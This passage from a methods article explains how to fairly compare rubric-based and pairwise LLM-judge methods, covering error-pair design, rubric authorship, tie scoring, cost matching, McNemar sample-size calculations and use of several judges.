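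All four methods can produce an overall verdict (a score or a preference), so the verdict should be the main measure. In the two methods with criteria, the judge can also mark each criterion for every response it sees, and a program can total the marks with the same weights.

Judges must also have the same source material under all four methods, since a judge with the source has a large advantage over one without it. When a judge scores one response at a time, it must not see the other response earlier in the same conversation or batch. Asgari and colleagues put at most one response per source in each batch and gave the responses meaningless labels.

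### The pairs

The test needs four kinds of pair.

| Pair | Correct verdict | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One sound response, one flawed | The sound one is better | Hits |
| One sound response, one flawed but longer or more polished | The sound one is better | Hits despite a distraction |
| A sound response and a harmless edit of it | Equal, both sound | False alarms |
| Two responses with the same error | Equal, both flawed | Detection of shared errors |

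A fair comparison should use both planted errors, whose locations are known, and natural errors, because planted ones may be unlike the mistakes that models make. Pairs with natural errors should consist of separately written responses, so that the judge can't find the error just by looking for the words that differ.

The errors should also range in severity from a slip in a detail to a mistake that reverses the conclusion, and experts should grade that severity before any judge runs. The mix of severities has a large effect on the result. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 compared pairs of responses that had tied when scored individually. It chose correctly in 66% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94% of pairs with a large one. Adding deliberately bad responses to the set raised the agreement between individual scores and the reference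 labels from 68% to 88%, although the judge was no better at the hard cases. Results for each level of severity are therefore more useful than an overall average.

Human readers need to check the polished pairs, because good formatting can be a real advantage. *Judging the Judges* compared answers in plain prose with the same content formatted with headings and lists. Two annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73–97% of the time, so most of the judges' preference looks like bias. The polished response should also appear first in exactly half the pairs. In the same study's length test, the longer response came first in 34 of 50 pairs, so counting how often judges chose the first response would have mixed position bias with length bias.

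People also have to label the natural errors. Two experts should search every response independently, including the supposedly sound ones, without seeing any AI verdicts, and a third should settle disagreements. They should record where each error is and why it is wrong. If the experts scored or compared the responses, the standard would depend on one of the two methods being compared. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about quality in general, which is why they created their quality levels by prompting.

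Harmless edits need the same scrutiny, since the high false-alarm rates in FOCUS may partly reflect edits that weren't harmless.

### Who writes the rubric

The person who writes the rubric must not know which errors are in the test. Otherwise the criteria will fit those errors, and the rubric will seem to cover far more than it would in practice.

Asgari and colleagues' main experiment shows how large this effect can be. An AI agent inspected made-up cloud computing accounts and reported their security problems. Someone who knew the planned scenario wrote one of the rubrics, with six criteria per account. This rubric caught all 60 reports with planned flaws, but none of another 12 reports that left out a real security problem outside the scenario. A test with only the planned flaws would have given it a hit rate of 100%.

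Under a different rubric, a report passed only if it mentioned every other real weakness in the account. This rubric caught all 12 unplanned omissions but passed only 83% of the correct reports, compared with 97% for the first rubric.

A fair procedure is to give the rubric writer the task and the source but not the responses, and to have someone else plant the errors. The writer can know which mistakes are common in the subject, because anyone writing a rubric for real use would know that too.

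A rubric written this way may still be too strict. The rubrics Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the security task failed more than 90% of the correct reports, mostly because they required things nobody had asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems. After Opus saw 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail" and revised one of these rubrics, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to at least 81%. When Opus instead revised the human-written rubric without labels, reviewing it for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds, the share fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another.

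The developer should try out the rubric on a separate set of labelled tasks, revise it if necessary and then freeze it before the real test. The developer should also revise the prompts for the other methods the same number of times, using the same tasks. If the developer revises only the rubric, the comparison partly measures that extra work.

### Scoring both methods alike

The pairwise judge should have four possible verdicts: the first response is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or both are flawed. It should judge every pair in both orders. For pairs with one flawed response, a correct choice earns 1 point, a tie earns half a point, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The pair's score is the average over the two orders.

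A fair comparison converts the scores given to individual responses into verdicts on the same pairs used for pairwise comparison, as in JudgmentBench. The response with the higher score wins, and equal scores earn half a point.

Studies of pairwise judges often use a stricter rule, counting a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both presentation orders. *ReportLogic* (2026) used this rule to compare judging with no rubric, a general rubric and a rubric written for the particular reports. The rule was fair there because every method was pairwise. It would be unfair in a comparison with single scoring, because a judge that guessed at random would get 25% in pairwise comparison and 50% with single scores.

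How ties are handled can change the result just as much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, pairwise comparison beat single scoring by 20 points when each tie counted as half, but by only 6 points (81% to 75%) when ties were left out. Leaving out ties removes far more pairs for single scoring, so the 81% and 75% were measured on different sets of pairs. It is best to report several figures. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) reports accuracy on all pairs, accuracy on decided pairs, the share of pairs decided, the tie rate and the rate of invalid outputs.

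Giving ties half credit measures how well a method ranks responses, but not how often it raises false alarms. On the harmless edits, any verdict that one version is better is a false alarm, and the developer should count verdicts for the original separately from verdicts for the edited version.

This creates a difficulty for rubrics with many possible totals, because two equally good responses will rarely get exactly the same score. The developer therefore has to choose a margin within which scores count as equal. Pairwise comparison can have a similar cut-off if the judge states the probability that the first response is better and values close to 50% count as ties. (Asking GPT-5 for such a probability worked better than using the probabilities of its output tokens, with average calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.27.)

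The two cut-offs allow a fair test of detection:

1. On separate tasks, set both cut-offs so that each method has the same false-alarm rate, say 10%.
2. Keep the cut-offs fixed and run the real test.
3. Report each method's hit rate, counting a hit only when the sound response wins outright, along with its false-alarm rate on the new pairs.

For pairwise comparison, the developer averages the stated probabilities from the two orders and then applies the cut-off, so each pair counts as either a hit or a miss. If the false-alarm rates no longer match in the real test, a higher hit rate may again reflect strictness.

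Each judge needs its own cut-offs. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models rate security reports from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a pass. Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56% and Opus 5.5 passed 79%. Comparing the models at a shared cut-off would mainly have measured how readily each one gives a 5.

The separate tasks also have to be varied. In the same study, a revised rubric changed no verdicts on the four accounts set aside for checking, but on the other eight it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 96% to 71%.

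None of this shows whether a method would reject a flawed response when there is no better alternative. Single-response methods need a pass mark to do this, set on the same separate tasks as the other cut-offs. Pairwise judges can reject both responses only by calling both flawed, so the developer should report how often they do this on pairs with a shared error and on pairs with no error.

### Matching the cost

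Compute is easy to match when the test consists of separate pairs. In pairwise comparison, a judge that sees both orders reads each response twice, so the single-response methods should also score each response twice. With a 200-token question and 1,000-token responses, single scoring then takes 4,800 input tokens per pair, and pairwise comparison takes 4,400. Listing the score options in a different order the second time also reduces the order bias that *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found in rubric grading.

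The costs diverge when there are many responses to the same task. The table shows the number of calls for ten.

| Design | Calls |
|---|---|
| Single judgements, with the whole rubric in one call | 10 |
| Single judgements, with ten criteria in separate calls | 100 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 90 |
| Every pair, in one random order | 45 |
| Every response against one anchor, in both orders | 20 |
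| Each response in four sampled pairs, in one random order | 20 |

Pairwise comparison doesn't always take more calls than rubric grading. With three responses, as in JudgmentBench, a rubric with a separate call for each of ten criteria takes 30 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes six. Three responses also make exactly three pairs, so JudgmentBench doesn't show that the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses.

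Tokens or money are a better measure of a judging budget than the number of calls, because each pairwise call has a longer input. In *SEAL* (2026), scoring eight candidate programs individually took 8 calls per task, and comparing every pair in one order took 28. Individual scoring used more than a quarter as many calls but cost only about a tenth as much.

The developer should therefore report the comparison once with the same responses and once with the same budget, because the winner can change. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, pairwise comparison beat single scoring on separate pairs. In a stricter test that accounted for token use, the judge had to choose the best of four responses, and comparing all six pairs did worse than single scoring. This was true for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. If one method needs fewer tokens, the developer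 can use the remaining budget for repeated judgements or a more capable judge.

Comparing every response with a single anchor response keeps the number of judge calls proportional to the number of responses. But when two responses both beat the anchor, the developer learns little about which of them is better, and the ranking can depend on the choice of anchor. The anchor also shouldn't be the original version of a response that was edited to contain an error, because the judge could then find the error by spotting the difference between the two.

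Judging only a sample of pairs works well for ranking, since a Bradley-Terry model can estimate the missing comparisons. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* tested two reduced judging budgets, and neither reversed the order of any two search systems that the full budget had separated. Sampling is riskier for detecting errors because a flawed response may never be compared with a sound one. A knockout bracket has a similar weakness, since one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate, but it requires few calls. SEAL's simplest bracket needs only 8 for eight candidates, one to seed them and seven for the matches.

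### How many pairs the test needs

The methods judge the same pairs, so the analysis should compare their results pair by pair. McNemar's test does this for results that are either right or wrong. It ignores the pairs on which both methods were right or both were wrong, and tests whether one method was right on more of the remaining pairs than chance would explain.

Let $u$ be the share of pairs on which exactly one method is right, and let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy that the developer wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the required number of pairs is about

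$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{u}+0.84\sqrt{u-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose that exactly one method is right on 20% of the pairs, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 5 points. Then

$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.20}+0.84\sqrt{0.20-0.0025}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 625$$

With 625 pairs, the two methods would differ on about 125, and a true difference of 5 percentage points would split those roughly 78 to 47.

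| Pairs on which exactly one method is right | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 75 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 625 | 155 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 | 235 |

A pilot on the separate tasks can provide an estimate of $u$. If each method judged a different set of pairs, the test would need many more pairs, about 1,090 per method for accuracies of 75% and 80%.

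*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) warns of an easy mistake with standard sample-size calculators. In one example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the results have a correlation of 0.3. Three common tools or formulas give a sample size of 736. A user might multiply this by 0.7 to allow for the pairing and get 515, about half the correct figure of 1,028.

Very small tests can detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act within their authorization, has 45 paired scenarios for each comparison. If two methods differed on nine of the 45 pairs, the result would be significant on an exact McNemar test only if one method did better on at least eight of the nine, a difference of 16 percentage points. If they differed on five or fewer, no split would be significant. The usual error bars are also unreliable at this size,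 and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

McNemar's test doesn't suit the ranking measure, because a pair can earn a quarter or half a point. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for such scores. This involves drawing many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the methods for each one. The spread of these differences gives the margin of error.

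### Pairs from the same task

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but several pairs from one task usually aren't. If a judge doesn't know when water is densest, it may fail on every pair about ice. With $m$ pairs per task and a correlation of $r$ between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r$$

With five pairs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, which raises the required number of pairs from 625 to 875. The factor can be much larger. In one of Kotawala's comparisons between two language models, 432 questions would have been enough if they were independent. Because the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects, the comparison needed 13,621 questions.

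The bootstrap should therefore resample whole tasks, keeping everything from each task together, including all its pairs, both orders and all four methods. With human judges, it also has to account for differences between them. Yang and colleagues resampled lawyers first, then tasks within each lawyer's work. They estimated the advantage of pairwise comparison at 12.7 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

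Verdicts on different criteria of the same response don't count as independent items. When Rao and Callison-Burch added graded examples to a judge's prompt for the chemistry answers, 54 verdicts became correct and 32 became wrong. A test that treated all 86 changes as independent would give a significant result, with a p-value of about 0.02. They rightly didn't run that test, because each answer had several criteria.

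The developer should name one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of showing a second response to a judge that has criteria. Testing three comparisons, with the usual correction for multiple tests, takes about a third more pairs than testing one. Checking whether the benefits of criteria and a second response partly overlap takes roughly twice as many pairs as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate is a difference between two differences.

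### Several judges

Researchers should run the whole experiment with at least three judges and report each judge's results separately, because the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch graded Google's and OpenAI's research agents on the same 65 questions with the same rubrics. Google's agent was significantly better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge (p = 0.003) but not when Gemini 3 Flash was (p = 0.22).

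At least one judge should be unrelated to the models that wrote the responses and planted the errors. Adding judges makes the result more general, but it isn't a substitute for adding pairs, because the sample is still 625 pairs when three judges evaluate the same 625.

With five pairs per task, the full test needs about 875 pairs with one flawed response. Another 220 pairs with harmless edits would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in false alarms, and 220 pairs with shared errors would be enough to detect a difference of that size on shared errors. Each of these 1,315 pairs takes 12 calls (four for each single-response method and two for each pairwise method), so one judge makes about 16,000 calls. The human labels are likely to cost far more. If two experts each spent ten minutes on all 2,630 responses, they would need almost 880 hours in total. Planted errors greatly reduce this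 time, because an expert who has checked the original response only has to check the edit.
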